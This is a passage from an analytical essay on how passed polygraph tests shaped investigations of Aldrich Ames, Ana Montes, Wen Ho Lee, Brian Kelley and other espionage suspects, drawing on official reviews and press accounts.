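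The earlier case may also have made Ames's story seem more plausible to the investigator. He had just seen a suspicious fortune turn out to be family money, and Ames was offering much the same explanation. That reaction would be understandable, but this is a guess about what he was thinking.

### What the 1991 pass cost

The 1991 pass could have affected only part of the four years between the Treasury's reply and the arrest.

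| Period | Length | Main reasons for the time taken | Could the 1991 pass have caused delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 1990 | 8 months | Training and other leads | No |
| September 1990 to April 1991 | 7 months | Waiting for the routine test | No, it had not happened yet |
| April 1991 to March 1992 | 11 months | The pass, the Bogotá report, a false lead and work on the wider list | Yes, in part |
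| March to August 1992 | 5 months | Getting and analysing financial records | No |
| August 1992 to February 1994 | 18 months | Slow briefing of the FBI and the search for proof | No |

The pass could therefore reasonably have delayed the search by eleven months at most. That estimate assumes that, without the pass, investigators would have gone straight to the banks in April 1991. They had not done so in the previous seventeen months, and some of them did not know that they could, so the real delay was probably much shorter. It also overlaps with the two years that the Inspector General blamed on understaffing, so the two cannot be added together.

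Waiting for the test may have delayed the search by up to seven months, but the delay would have been the same if Ames had failed.

Neither examination could have prevented Ames's worst betrayal. On 13 June 1985 he gave the KGB documents identifying more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources, and he continued to supply names that summer. He took his first polygraph as a spy almost eleven months later. The Soviet Union executed ten of the agents the CIA lost.

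Failing to catch Ames in the 1986 examination did more harm than failing to catch him in 1991, because he spent the next three years in Rome handing over bags of documents. The public account does not show that investigators later relied on the 1986 result to hold back the search, although the December 1990 memorandum recorded that he had passed.

Ames went on spying after April 1991. In August 1992 he prepared a package on CIA activity in Moscow and the CIA's plans to recruit Russian officials. In March 1993 he wrote to his handlers about the agency's budget and staff and enclosed classified documents. If the pass did delay the search by eleven months, and the later steps would have taken just as long without it, the FBI would have arrested him in about March 1993. The pass would then be partly responsible for whatever he gave away between that date and his actual arrest in February 1994.

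Identifying Ames earlier might not have kept secrets from him before his arrest. By October 1992 the joint unit was fairly sure that he was the spy, but the CIA made no deliberate effort to limit what he could read. In November 1993, while the FBI was watching him, a computer upgrade at his office allowed him to copy large numbers of classified files onto disks. The FBI arrested him before he could pass them on.

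## Ana Montes and the checks that cleared her

Ames's money gave investigators a lead, though they were slow to follow it. Ana Montes took little from the Cubans beyond her expenses, lived alone in a modest flat and was one of the most admired analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). An unnamed senior DIA official told The Washington Times that she showed none of the usual signs of a spy, such as unexplained wealth, money problems or crime. A search of her bank records would probably have found nothing, so little harm could have come from skipping that search because she had passed a polygraph.

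The fullest public account of how Montes escaped notice is the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), which the House intelligence committee requested. The office examined more than 250,000 pages of records and interviewed 78 current and former government employees, as well as Montes. The government has released more than one copy of the review, but much the same passages are blacked out in each, including most of the account of her polygraph.

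These were the main checks on Montes before the FBI opened a case against her.

| Date | Check | What officials found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1980 | FBI investigation for a Justice Department job | Nothing adverse | Eligible for Top Secret access |
| August 1985 | DIA review and interview | Nothing that ruled her out | Job offer and interim clearance |
| June 1986 | Background investigation | A false claim to a degree, and doubts about her trustworthiness | Access continued |
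| 1991 | Reinvestigation | Another false statement | Access renewed |
| Reportedly March 1994 | Polygraph examination | A pass | Access continued |
| April to November 1996 | Inquiry after a colleague's warning | Witnesses confirmed her account | No further investigation |
| September 1996 to March 1997 | Reinvestigation | No concerns | Access continued |

### Hired without a polygraph

Montes joined the Justice Department in 1979 and soon became a paralegal handling requests for government records. The FBI investigated her in March 1980 and heard only praise. That was probably fair, because Cuban intelligence did not recruit her until late 1984, after a fellow student at Johns Hopkins University introduced her to one of its officers. She made her first secret trip to Cuba in March 1985 and applied to the DIA that June.

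The CIA and the NSA gave applicants a polygraph, but the DIA did not. It was still setting up a polygraph unit when Montes started work there in September 1985. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, she knew when she applied that the DIA would not test her. This may have made the agency more attractive to her, though she also wanted the secret information it held about the war in Nicaragua, of which it had plenty.

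Montes started with an interim Top Secret clearance while the Defense Investigative Service looked into her background. Her office was short of analysts and asked the Defense Intelligence Agency to give her wider access at once. In February 1986, four months before the investigators finished, the agency cleared her for sensitive compartmented information, a category of closely guarded intelligence. The rules allowed this, partly because she had a clean result from 1980, which came from an FBI background investigation and not a polygraph.

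In June 1986 the investigators reported that they doubted Montes's trustworthiness and that she had claimed a master's degree Johns Hopkins had not yet granted her, apparently because she owed the university money. They also reported that a Justice Department official had suggested she was disloyal because she opposed American policy in Nicaragua. Montes replied that criticising the government was her right. She later said the interview taught her to be much more careful about voicing her opinions.

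The background investigation gave the DIA a reason to look harder at Montes. Officials thought the personnel office should consider dismissing her while she was still on probation, but they could not agree whether the findings were a security problem or a personnel problem. They exchanged informal notes, took no formal action and left her access in place. She passed a polygraph years later.

### The lie recorded in 1991

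The DIA reinvestigated Montes in 1991, on its normal five-year cycle. Five colleagues and supervisors spoke well of her. In an interview, however, she admitted lying on her 1985 application about the date of an incident, apparently involving drugs. She had written that it happened in 1979, but it happened in 1982, while she was working for the Justice Department. She said she had feared that the truth would keep her from getting the job, and that the lie had bothered her ever since. Two days later she contacted the investigator again to report something else from her student days.

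In the same interview she denied any involvement with a hostile intelligence service. Confessing to smaller things may have made this denial more believable to the investigators, but that is a guess.

The officials who reviewed the case in October 1991 wrote that Montes seemed to "twist the truth" to suit her needs and that her honesty was still some cause for concern. They renewed her access anyway because the original lie was six years old. They also thought the long interviews should have impressed on her how serious her omissions were.

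Five months later Montes used the Privacy Act, which lets people request government files about themselves, to ask for her security records. The DIA released all its investigative material to her. She photographed the reports and gave the pictures to the Cubans. Montes said the Cubans were less interested in the contents than in the fact that an American official could get them.

### The polygraph she passed

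Montes's polygraph is usually dated to March 1994. The released review by the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General is consistent with that date but does not confirm it. Its chapter covering 1979 to 1994 mentions that she got through one polygraph examination, but the details of the test are blacked out. *Cuban spy passed polygraph at least once*, a Miami Herald story (Johnson, 2002), reported that her lawyer knew she had passed but not when. The DIA would not tell the newspaper whether it had tested her at all.

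The DIA could use only two kinds of polygraph examination, one of counterintelligence scope and one for resolving a particular security issue. Defense Department rules listed six permitted questions for the first kind, including "Have you ever engaged in espionage or sabotage against the United States?" and one about unauthorised contact with representatives of a foreign government. Montes had been meeting Cuban handlers in Washington restaurants every two or three weeks.

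If the examiner followed the list, Montes faced a harder test than Ames, because she would have had to tell several plain lies. Ames reacted to a question about being pitched, which he may have answered truthfully. Perhaps Montes could have quibbled only with the question of whether she had ever given or sold "classified materials", because she memorised secrets at her desk and wrote them down later instead of taking documents out of the building.

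How she passed is not publicly known. Cuban intelligence trained her as a spy during her first trip to the island. It was a capable service and had run double agents against American agencies until a defector exposed them in 1987. The released text does not show whether the Cubans also prepared her for the polygraph. The Inspector General recommended more research and training on countermeasures, which are deliberate attempts to distort a polygraph result. This suggests the office thought they were relevant to her case, but its reasons are blacked out. Montes also believed her spying was morally right, which may have calmed her, though nobody has published evidence that this belief affected her charts.

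Nobody can now settle the question by looking at the charts. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, the DIA kept the written report of an examination in the employee's security file but kept the charts for only 90 days. If the 1994 date is right, Montes's charts were gone long before anyone at the DIA reported her. The FBI, by contrast, was able to reread Ames's 1986 charts seven years later.

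The Inspector General nevertheless called the DIA's polygraph programme effective because annual inspections had found that it met Defense Department standards. Such inspections can show that examiners follow the rules but not how many spies have passed.

### A colleague's warning

On 24 February 1996 Cuban fighters shot down two small aircraft belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group based in Florida. The day before, American officials had met representatives of the Center for Defense Information, a Washington think tank that had recently organised a tour of Cuba for retired American officers. Montes had arranged the meeting. Within a day or so of the shootdown, one of the think tank's representatives told the press that the US government shared the blame.

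One of Montes's colleagues doubted this was a coincidence. In April he told the DIA he thought Cuban intelligence had orchestrated the events, with her help, to influence American opinion. He also thought she had behaved oddly at the Pentagon during the crisis. He had heard that she received a phone call, became agitated and left two hours early. Montes said she had gone home exhausted.

A DIA special agent interviewed Montes on 13 November, seven months after the warning. She at first thought the interview was part of the routine reinvestigation she was then undergoing. She relaxed when she realised it was about the shootdown, and answered every question satisfactorily. The agent also interviewed other officials who knew about the February meeting. They confirmed her account, and the agent could not substantiate the colleague's allegations.

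The agent had tested a theory about one meeting. Montes could be truthful about it and still be a spy, so the witnesses who supported her could not settle whether she was one. Her relief fits this, because questions about the shootdown apparently threatened her less than a general review of her life would have.

The Defense Investigative Service finished its part of Montes's reinvestigation in December 1996, and the DIA finished in March 1997. Neither noted any security concern, despite the doubts about her honesty that the DIA had recorded in 1991 and a colleague's accusation less than a year earlier. It is unclear whether the investigators knew about the accusation. Over the next few months the DIA gave her access to more restricted programmes.

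### The pass and the 1996 inquiry

According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, the DIA believed Montes in 1996 because of her answers and the witnesses who confirmed them. The released account of the inquiry does not mention the polygraph she had passed, though some of the surrounding text is blacked out and could refer to it. The idea that the polygraph also helped persuade the DIA is therefore an inference.

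The written report of Montes's polygraph pass should have been in her security file, where the agent could have read it. A finding that she had shown no deception about espionage would have made her colleague's theory look less likely. The DIA could also have given her a second polygraph about the specific allegation, but the released account contains no sign that it did. The earlier pass may have made another test seem unnecessary.

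However, the DIA had been just as forgiving before Montes took a polygraph. In 1986 and again in 1991, it had evidence that she had lied, but it let her keep her access both times. In 1996 it had only a colleague's suspicions, and the witnesses it found supported her. It might well have ended that inquiry the same way if she had never taken the test.

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General wrote that the DIA had few concerns about Montes and traced the significant one to the 1996 shootdown. The Washington Times reported that she first came under suspicion in 1994, in which case the polygraph could have helped dispel an earlier suspicion. But the newspaper also dated her arrest to October 2001, a month late, so its 1994 date may also be wrong.

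Johnson reported the general complaint that polygraphs create a false sense of security, but none of the critics he quoted described a decision about Montes that depended on her having passed one.

### The search for an unknown Cuban agent

By 1998 the FBI was looking for a Cuban agent inside the American intelligence community, without knowing the agent's name or employer. Investigators first thought the agent most likely worked at the CIA. In April 1998 officials agreed that their key lead was information about a trip the agent had made to the US naval base at Guantanamo Bay. The search for travel records did not identify the agent, partly because the military routinely destroyed some of them after six months.

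The FBI also had a clue containing the word "safe". SAFE, short for Support for the Analysts' File Environment, was a classified computer system that DIA analysts used for messages. The FBI investigators did not make the connection, and the DIA later said they had no logical basis for making it. Someone who worked at the DIA could have recognised the name.

An FBI supervisor told the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General that the agents were methodically eliminating possible leads one at a time. The Defense Department was on their list, but they had not reached it. Meanwhile, Montes gained access to more secret programmes in January 1999 and February 2000.

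DIA investigators learned the basic facts of the search in September 2000. By the DIA's account, they identified Montes as a suspect the same day and contacted the FBI squad handling the case. The FBI "summarily rejected" her as a suspect, and the DIA investigators argued their case over several contentious meetings. At a meeting on 13 October, they persuaded the FBI that the evidence against her was sufficient. The released text does not explain why the FBI resisted or suggest that her polygraph was the reason.

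That autumn the National Intelligence Council, which advises the Director of Central Intelligence and policymakers, accepted Montes for a fellowship. She would have had to pass another polygraph to take it up. In February 2001 the director of the DIA froze all such temporary assignments, saying the agency was overextended. The Washington Times reported that the freeze blocked her move. The freeze also postponed her polygraph, and the FBI continued to build its case through surveillance.

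The attacks of 11 September 2001 cut the investigation short. Montes had just joined a team that would assess bomb damage in Afghanistan, and the director of the DIA wanted the matter resolved before the bombing began. The FBI would have preferred to keep watching her in case she led it to other Cuban spies, but it arrested her at work on 21 September.

### What delayed her identification

The failure to share information is the best-supported explanation for the delay in catching Montes. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General concluded that reluctance to share information allowed her to keep spying for "a number of years". It blamed this on indifferent managers, rivalry between agencies and personal dislikes, and found at least eleven examples of management indifference. Defense Department officials complained that the FBI took their information and gave little back.

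The DIA's quick identification of Montes supports this conclusion. About 29 months passed between the Guantanamo meeting in April 1998 and the DIA's identification of her. Had the FBI shared everything at the start, the DIA might have saved most of that time. But 29 months is an upper limit, because the DIA said its staff did not focus on their own agency until further details of the case became available, and it is unclear when the FBI first had those details.

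The belief that the agent worked at the CIA made the lack of sharing worse, because it gave investigators less reason to show the clues to the DIA, whose staff were best placed to understand them. The Inspector General did not estimate how much delay this caused. Any such delay cannot be added to the 29 months, because both explanations cover the same period.

The Inspector General thought that the DIA may also have lost time because it had no written procedures for referring a suspect to the FBI. The DIA disagreed, replying that the FBI took eight or nine months on average to answer a formal referral and that talking to its agents in person was faster. Talking in person does seem to have been faster in September 2000, when the FBI accepted the case within weeks.

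Montes's reputation is harder to weigh. Her supervisors rated her work very highly, and in the late 1980s they certified each year that they knew of no security problem. In the mid-1990s she received one of the Director of Central Intelligence's highest awards. One senior supervisor knew that her politics leaned left but never questioned her loyalty. Her good work was genuine, but it also served Cuba because it helped her gain more access and become the DIA's leading Cuba analyst.

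No official is on record as dismissing a warning about Montes because of her appraisals or her polygraph, though both may have made her seem an unlikely spy. The appraisals began soon after she joined the DIA and continued for most of her career, so if the agency gave her the benefit of the doubt in 1996, they may have influenced that decision more than a single polygraph two years earlier.

### More testing after a missed spy

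After Ames, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence urged the CIA to be more cautious about polygraph results. After Montes, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General emphasized more and better testing. It recommended that the DIA polygraph every applicant for a job with access to Top Secret material, and that the Defense Department improve countermeasures training and keep charts for at least 35 years. The released text does not recommend giving less weight to a passed test.

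To support testing applicants, the Inspector General cited CIA officials who considered the polygraph a cheap and quick part of hiring. CIA policy allowed an applicant with "clean" charts to get temporary access to secrets before the full background investigation was complete. The DIA had given Montes early access in 1986 without a polygraph. A spy who could beat the test might have gained similar access at the CIA by passing it.

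After Montes was arrested, the government used the polygraph again to check whether she was telling the truth. Her plea agreement required her to take further examinations, and Johnson reported that her 25-year sentence depended on the results showing she had been candid. Drew Richardson, a retired FBI agent who had written his doctoral dissertation on polygraph research, called this "utterly, unbelievably stupid". The Inspector General thought her old charts might have been useful for comparison. They would have shown how Montes reacted when she was lying about espionage, but the DIA had not kept them.

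## Other passes that were believed, doubted or reversed

Official reviewers reconstructed what investigators did after Ames and Montes passed. For most other spies said to have beaten a polygraph, the public evidence is a sentence or two in a newspaper. The government has published more about two suspects who also passed. The FBI suspected Wen Ho Lee, a nuclear weapons scientist at the Los Alamos laboratory, of spying for China, but no court ever convicted him of espionage. The FBI also mistook Brian Kelley, a CIA officer, for a Russian spy and later exonerated him.

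| Case | Examination | Other evidence at the time | What officials did next | Evidence for the pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larry Wu-Tai Chin | CIA employee tests, dates unpublished | Wealth beyond his salary | Kept him on until he retired in 1981 | Press only |
| Cuban agents of the CIA | Vetting of recruited sources, reportedly in the mid-1980s | Little published | Went on using their reports | A former official, quoted in the press |
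| Wen Ho Lee | Suspect test, 23 December 1998 | Access to weapons secrets, foreign travel, an old contact with another suspect | Suspended his access; the local FBI office nearly dropped him | Justice Department review |
| Brian Kelley | Reportedly a test under a pretext, before August 1999 | Knowledge of a compromised case, behaviour the FBI found suspicious | Kept pursuing him | His lawyer, a friend and popular retellings |

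### Larry Wu-Tai Chin and Karl Koecher

Chin spied for China inside the CIA, perhaps for thirty years, until the FBI arrested him in 1985. In the Miami Herald story that reported Montes's pass, Johnson wrote that Chin had also beaten the CIA's polygraph, but gave no dates. William Rusher, the publisher of National Review, wrote in a Washington Times column that Chin must have been tested "dozens of times" and beaten the test every time (*Polygraph tests take it on the Chin*, 1986).

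Rusher cited no record of any test. He reasoned that the CIA tested all its employees at regular intervals and that Chin was surely no exception. But according to Sullivan, the former CIA examiner, the agency rarely retested anyone before 1976. Even if it had kept to its five-year schedule after that, Chin would have had one or at most two retests before he retired in 1981. He may well have passed a test or two, but "dozens" is almost certainly wrong.

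In another version, from Salon's 1999 article *Spies and lies*, Chin passed at first and failed later, after investigators had gathered a great deal of other evidence. The article gives the wrong year for Ames's arrest and the wrong month for Lee's test, so its details need confirmation from another source.

Chin's money might have exposed him. Rusher reported that Chin bought property around Washington and told friends he had a system for winning at Las Vegas. As with Ames, someone could have checked that story. There is no published record of a CIA official deciding to overlook the money because Chin had passed the polygraph.

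Karl Koecher, a Czechoslovak agent who worked for the CIA as a translator in the 1970s, often appears beside Chin in lists of spies who passed. The claim usually comes without a date, an examiner's finding or any account of what the CIA did next, so it adds very little. It is at least plausible, because Sullivan wrote that in 1979 Czechoslovak intelligence was the only service that trained its agents to beat the polygraph. He also wrote that a CIA examiner caught one of those agents that year, after the man had worked with the FBI for four years.

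### The CIA's Cuban sources

The CIA also polygraphs foreigners it has recruited, to find out whether they are double agents. Sullivan traced the practice to the Korean War, when examiners tested members of teams that the South Koreans were sending into the North and discovered that the Chinese had taken over the operation. After that success, the agency used the polygraph much more on its agents abroad.

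A mistaken pass lets an employee keep access to secrets, but it gives a source credibility, and analysts may then believe false reports for years.

On 6 June 1987 Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer based in Czechoslovakia, drove to Vienna and turned himself over to American diplomats. Anderson and Van Atta reported in *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War* that he told the CIA nearly every spy it had recruited in Cuba since the early 1960s was loyal to Fidel Castro. Their sources in the agency said Aspillaga had given enough names and dates to be believed, and that invented information from these agents had reached Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan.

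Cuba soon boasted about the operation. State television ran a series on it that July, and the Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim* reported that ten self-described double agents held a press conference in Havana. One said he had received a medal from the CIA.

Estimates of the total are similar. Benjamin Fischer, once the CIA's chief historian, put it at about four dozen and said that Cuban television had shown 27, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure*. *Castro's Secrets*, the CIA's review of a book by the former CIA officer Brian Latell, gives more than four dozen. Fischer quoted Latell in his own article, so the two estimates may not be independent.

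These are counts of double agents, not polygraph results. The evidence that they passed comes mainly from Vincent Cannistraro, a former CIA counterterrorism official. After Ames's arrest, he told the Los Angeles Times, in *Kremlin Spy Suspect Eluded CIA Safeguards*, that "a series" of Cuban doubles had passed examinations and that this had been a terrible embarrassment in the mid-1980s. Salon wrote that "scores" of them had fooled the examiners. If there were only about fifty doubles, "scores" would mean that nearly all of them took the test and passed. Neither article gives the number tested or the number who passed, and no official count appears to be public.

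That count would be unusually useful. Aspillaga exposed a whole group at once, whatever their polygraph results had been, so the CIA could have used its files to work out what share of these double agents its examiners had passed. Even that share would probably make the test look worse than it was, because the CIA would presumably have already dropped any Cuban recruits who failed badly, and the group Aspillaga exposed would not have included them.

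It is also unclear whether the passes led the CIA to neglect other ways of checking its Cuban sources. Fischer blamed careerism and the agency's bureaucratic culture, and complained that nobody had made a serious inquiry afterwards. The Free Beacon's account of his article does not mention polygraphs. Fischer was also hardly neutral, since he had sued the CIA in 1996.

### Wen Ho Lee's charts

The best record of officials acting on a pass, and then acting on its reversal, comes from the Lee case. The Attorney General's Review Team (2000), in *The FBI's Investigation of Wen Ho Lee and Sylvia Lee*, went through the inquiry almost day by day and criticised nearly everyone in it. (Sylvia Lee was his wife.)

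By late 1998 the FBI had spent more than two years investigating whether Lee had given China information about the W-88, an American nuclear warhead, and had found very little. Ed Curran, an FBI veteran who ran counterintelligence for the Energy Department, the laboratory's parent agency, then learned that Lee could still see current weapons codes. Curran wanted to cut off that access at once. The FBI's Albuquerque office was not ready to interview Lee, so the Energy Department arranged its own short interview and had Wackenhut, a private security firm, run the polygraph. Curran told the reviewers that the interview was a "pretext" for removing Lee from classified work.

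Lee took the polygraph on 23 December 1998, just after returning from Taiwan. The examiner asked four relevant questions: whether Lee had committed espionage, had given classified weapons data to an unauthorised person, had been in contact with anyone in order to commit espionage, and had ever had personal contact with anyone he knew had committed it. Lee answered no to all four, and the examiner found that he was not deceptive. An FBI official later objected that "espionage" is a legal term and confusing in a polygraph question.

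Two FBI agents were waiting at the laboratory to question Lee if he failed the polygraph. When they asked Curran what to do if he passed, he said that was not going to happen. Afterwards the examiner told them that Lee "blew it away", and one agent was convinced that "we were barking up the wrong tree".

The Energy Department suspended Lee's access the next day anyway and gave the FBI thirty days to resolve the case. But the FBI agents lost much of their confidence in the case. One told the reviewers that going to interview Lee after the pass was like "begging him to sue me". They still interviewed him on 17 January, and he signed a statement four days later. On 22 January the Albuquerque office sent headquarters a memorandum that in effect cleared him. The office wrote that Lee had cooperated, passed the polygraph and signed a sworn statement, so it had no reason to think he was being deceptive.

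This memorandum, written at the time, gives a passed polygraph as a reason for no longer suspecting someone. No similar document has come to light in the Ames or Montes cases. According to the Attorney General's Review Team, the office had not yet searched Lee's computer files, interviewed his wife or spoken to many of his former colleagues and supervisors. One agent recalled that the office was considering "scaling back on Wen Ho Lee" and looking at other possibilities.

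The pass was only one influence on the memorandum. The office was also rushing to meet Curran's deadline and had sensible doubts about the case. The reviewers agreed that investigators might have picked their suspects using overly narrow criteria. They also found that Energy Department staff had seriously misrepresented matters when they first brought the allegation to the FBI. The office may therefore have been right to look beyond Lee, but a polygraph result it had not checked was a poor reason to do so.

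The FBI had polygraphed Lee before, after overhearing him in the early 1980s telephoning a scientist it suspected of passing secrets about the neutron bomb to China. His answers indicated deception on seven questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suspected Spy Faced Inquiry 15 Years Ago*. He explained himself, took the test again and passed, and the FBI marked the report "cleared". Ames had passed his 1986 examination in much the same way. The reviewers found that whoever wrote the January 1999 memorandum did not know what had happened before Lee's earlier pass.

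The office had also not had the December charts reviewed. It wrongly told headquarters that the Energy Department had refused to hand them over. The charts had been in the department's Albuquerque office the whole time, and an FBI agent collected them on the day of the memorandum.

By then the FBI office trusted Lee partly because the Energy Department's contractor had passed him. An Energy Department polygraph official was uneasy about Lee's answers on contacts and wanted to test him again. According to that official's note of 28 January, Curran replied that the FBI had reviewed the charts and seen no need for another test. But the FBI's Polygraph Unit did not review them until 2 February. Curran told the reviewers that the head of the Albuquerque office had been "very satisfied" with the result. If so, the Energy Department was relying on the FBI's confidence in a test that the department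 itself had supplied.

| Date | Who judged the result | Finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 1998 | Contractor's examiner | Not deceptive | FBI agents began to doubt the case |
| Early 1999 | Energy Department polygraph programme manager | Could not reproduce the pass; gave no opinion on truthfulness | Curran left further testing to the FBI |
| 2 February 1999 | FBI Polygraph Unit | Did not pass; "inconclusive if not deceptive" | Lee's return to classified work stopped |
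| 10 February 1999 | FBI examiner, in a new test | Deceptive on two questions, inconclusive on two | A long interview and a search in March |

The reversal came just in time to affect whether Lee returned to his old division. On 2 February Curran had told the Secretary of Energy that Lee would go back, and another official had signed the order. Curran rang FBI headquarters to ask if there was anything he should know first, and a senior official said no. Two hours later the same official rang back with the "really bad news" that the FBI's own reviewers thought Lee had failed.

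After the February test, the FBI decided it needed to question Lee in detail. At the start of an interview on 5 March, he agreed to let agents search his office. The search led them to evidence that he had mishandled some of the laboratory's most sensitive computer files. The reviewers thought the FBI might have found the evidence anyway after the laboratory dismissed him.

Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 felonies, but never with spying, and he spent nine months in solitary confinement. He denied giving anything to China. The case collapsed, and he pleaded guilty to one count of downloading sensitive material, according to Fox News's *Justice Department Releases Report on Wen Ho Lee Probe*.

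The reviewers who called the December pass a mistake meant that the examiner had misread the charts, but they did not show that Lee had lied about espionage. If he never spied, the contractor reached the right answer on espionage, perhaps by bad scoring, and the FBI's findings of deception were either false positives or reactions to something else he was hiding. It is hard to say which, because the released text blacks out the questions on which the FBI judged him deceptive.

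The people who overturned the pass also knew that Lee was the main suspect in an espionage case, a problem that probably affected the FBI's rereading of Ames's charts too. In *Lee Polygraph Scores*, CBS News published parts of the scorings that the examiner, a supervisor and a quality control reviewer each made of the December charts. Attkisson wrote in *Wen Ho Lee's Problematic Polygraph* that whether Lee passed depended on who was interpreting the charts. Members of the National Research Council committee also heard conflicting accounts of the examination.

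### Brian Kelley's correct pass

Kelley was innocent, so his pass was the right result. In 1989 he worked out a method that Moscow used to communicate with its deep-cover agents, which led investigators to Felix Bloch, an American diplomat suspected of spying. Somebody warned Bloch, and Kelley's knowledge of the case made him an obvious suspect. Years later it emerged that the leak came from Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001, according to The Washington Times (2011).

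The main official account is *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. Only a 31-page summary is public. It refers to Kelley as a CIA suspect and does not mention that he took a polygraph. The story of how investigators explained away his pass therefore comes from people who were on his side.

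Kelley's lawyer, John Moustakas, told CBS News that investigators treated the pass as evidence of guilt. He described their reasoning as "He's the ice man. He's the perfect spy. He can beat the polygraph." Pete Earley, an author and friend of Kelley, also wrote that Kelley's accusers took the result as proof that he was a skilled spy who knew how to fool a lie detector. Both accounts may have come from Kelley himself.

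Today I Found Out's *Spy Hunt*, a popular retelling, gives a milder version. It says that Kelley's superiors told him he needed a polygraph for a fictitious new assignment, and that he passed easily. The investigators were stunned but carried on, and *Spy Hunt* comments only that lie detectors are not very accurate.

Investigators who thought that a trained spy could pass as easily as an innocent man had good reason to ignore Kelley's pass, and the FBI could point to Ames as an example. They would then have been as suspicious of Kelley as before. A pass should have made him look guiltier only if investigators thought that spies pass more often than innocent people, which is hard to believe of any test worth giving. If they would also have counted a fail against him, no result could have helped him.

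The Inspector General's findings make the lawyer's version plausible but do not confirm it. The office found it understandable that the FBI had started with this suspect. But the squad became so sure of his guilt that it "lost a measure of objectivity", even though a long investigation had found no conclusive evidence. Part of its confidence came from a belief that he had been identified by an objective, scientific process. Although several senior FBI managers doubted that he was a KGB spy, the FBI sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that presented him as one and omitted important weaknesses and setbacks. It is unclear from the public summary whether the polygraph was among the omissions.

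The FBI also sent an agent to Kelley's house to pose as a Russian officer who had come to help him escape. Agents later confronted Kelley and told him they knew what he had been doing; The Week's *Brian Kelley, 1943–2011* dates this to August 1999. He was suspended and told he might face a capital charge, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Brian Kelley, 68, U.S. agent accused of being KGB spy* (2011).

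Hanssen was following the investigation himself, having come across it in the FBI's computer system in the spring of 1999. He found the suspect's name within a day and decided to warn the Russians to "save" him. The FBI never asked Hanssen to take a polygraph in 25 years, and until late 2000 its search for the spy had not included even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own staff.

### What investigators already believed

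The Albuquerque agents accepted Lee's pass within hours, while the squad pursuing Kelley apparently dismissed his. A pass may reassure people who are already inclined to drop a case but have little effect on those who are convinced of it. The agents at Los Alamos fit this pattern well. They welcomed a pass as a reason to stop because they were unprepared and afraid of being sued.

But these were different squads with different evidence, and the account of Kelley's pass is secondhand. The Lee case is a better comparison because two agencies reacted to the same result. Curran had decided before the test to remove Lee from classified work, and he did so even though Lee passed. The FBI agents were less sure and backed away.

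Even there, belief is only part of the explanation. Curran's job was to protect secrets, and he could suspend someone's access on fairly thin evidence. The FBI had to build a case that would stand up, and a pass would make that harder. Curran could be reassured too: he was ready to send Lee back to his division six weeks later, once the FBI seemed satisfied.

FBI agents in Albuquerque trusted Lee's result without waiting to see the charts, even though the bureau's experience with Ames gave them reason to be cautious about a pass. The FBI was starting to think Lee was innocent. It thought Kelley was guilty and, if the accounts of his case are right, dismissed his pass because polygraphs are unreliable.

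Investigators with strong independent evidence can reasonably stay suspicious after a pass, but the evidence against Kelley was weaker than the squad believed. A rule to give passes less weight would have helped in Albuquerque. It would not have helped Kelley, who needed someone to question the case against him.

### The cases that never become public

A spy who passed a polygraph becomes known only when something else exposes the spy, such as a defector or a bank record. The number of known cases therefore does not measure how often the polygraph fails.

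| What happened to the spy | Would the public hear of it? |
|---|---|
| Passed, and other evidence later exposed them | Often |
| Passed, and nobody ever caught them | No |
| Failed or confessed during an examination | Sometimes |
| Failed as an applicant or a recruited source, and the agency turned them away | Rarely |

The polygraph's successes can also stay hidden. Sullivan described a CIA employee who admitted during a routine test in 1977 that she had passed classified information to a foreign intelligence officer. The agency let her retire, over the FBI's protests, and nobody has named her publicly. Before a Senate hearing in February 1984, SECOM, the intelligence agencies' security committee, compiled cases of foreign attempts to penetrate the agencies, including people the polygraph caught after they had got through a conventional investigation. SECOM was gathering evidence in the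 polygraph's favour, so its examples cannot show how often the test succeeds, and a critic's list of misses has the same limitation.

When the National Research Council presented its findings in 2002, a committee member said that polygraph testing had never caught a spy. Sullivan objected in *A Rejoinder on Polygraph*, a letter published by the Federation of American Scientists, and named Sharon Scranage and Harold Nicholson as counterexamples. By his account, the committee member told him she had wanted to take the words back as soon as she said them.

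Some people on the lists of spies who passed may not belong there. In 1999 Salon listed Lee with Ames and Chin as an alleged spy who had passed, but nobody has proved that Lee was a spy. If the FBI had not identified Hanssen while prosecutors were still reviewing the case against Kelley, Kelley might have been added too, and critics of the polygraph would have counted a correct result as a failure.

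The same problem affects the evidence that passes weaken other checks. Governments order long reviews after a disaster, and reviewers then look for every point at which someone relaxed. They have no reason to write about an honest employee whose pass rightly ended a pointless inquiry, or an investigator who ignored a pass and caught a spy within a month. The Albuquerque memorandum proves that officials sometimes rely on a pass, but the known cases can't show how often. To find out, someone would have to sample closed security files, including routine ones, and compare what investigators did after a pass with what they did when there had been no test.

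## How much a pass should lower suspicion, and how much it does

Officials can work out how much a pass should reassure them even without a sample of closed security files. The answer depends on how many spies the test misses and how many honest people it flags. Without a more accurate test, an agency can reduce one of these numbers only by raising the other.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

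To illustrate the choice between a strict and a lenient threshold, the National Research Council calculated the results of each for an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of them spies. Under the strict threshold, examiners would fail people on fairly weak signs of deception, while under the lenient one they would fail people only on strong signs.

| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
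| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Honest employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Honest employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

Under the strict threshold, investigators have to look into 1,606 people to find eight of the ten spies. Under the lenient one, they look into only 41 people, but eight of the spies pass. The lenient test still classifies more than 99.5 percent of the workforce correctly, because nearly everyone is honest and passes.

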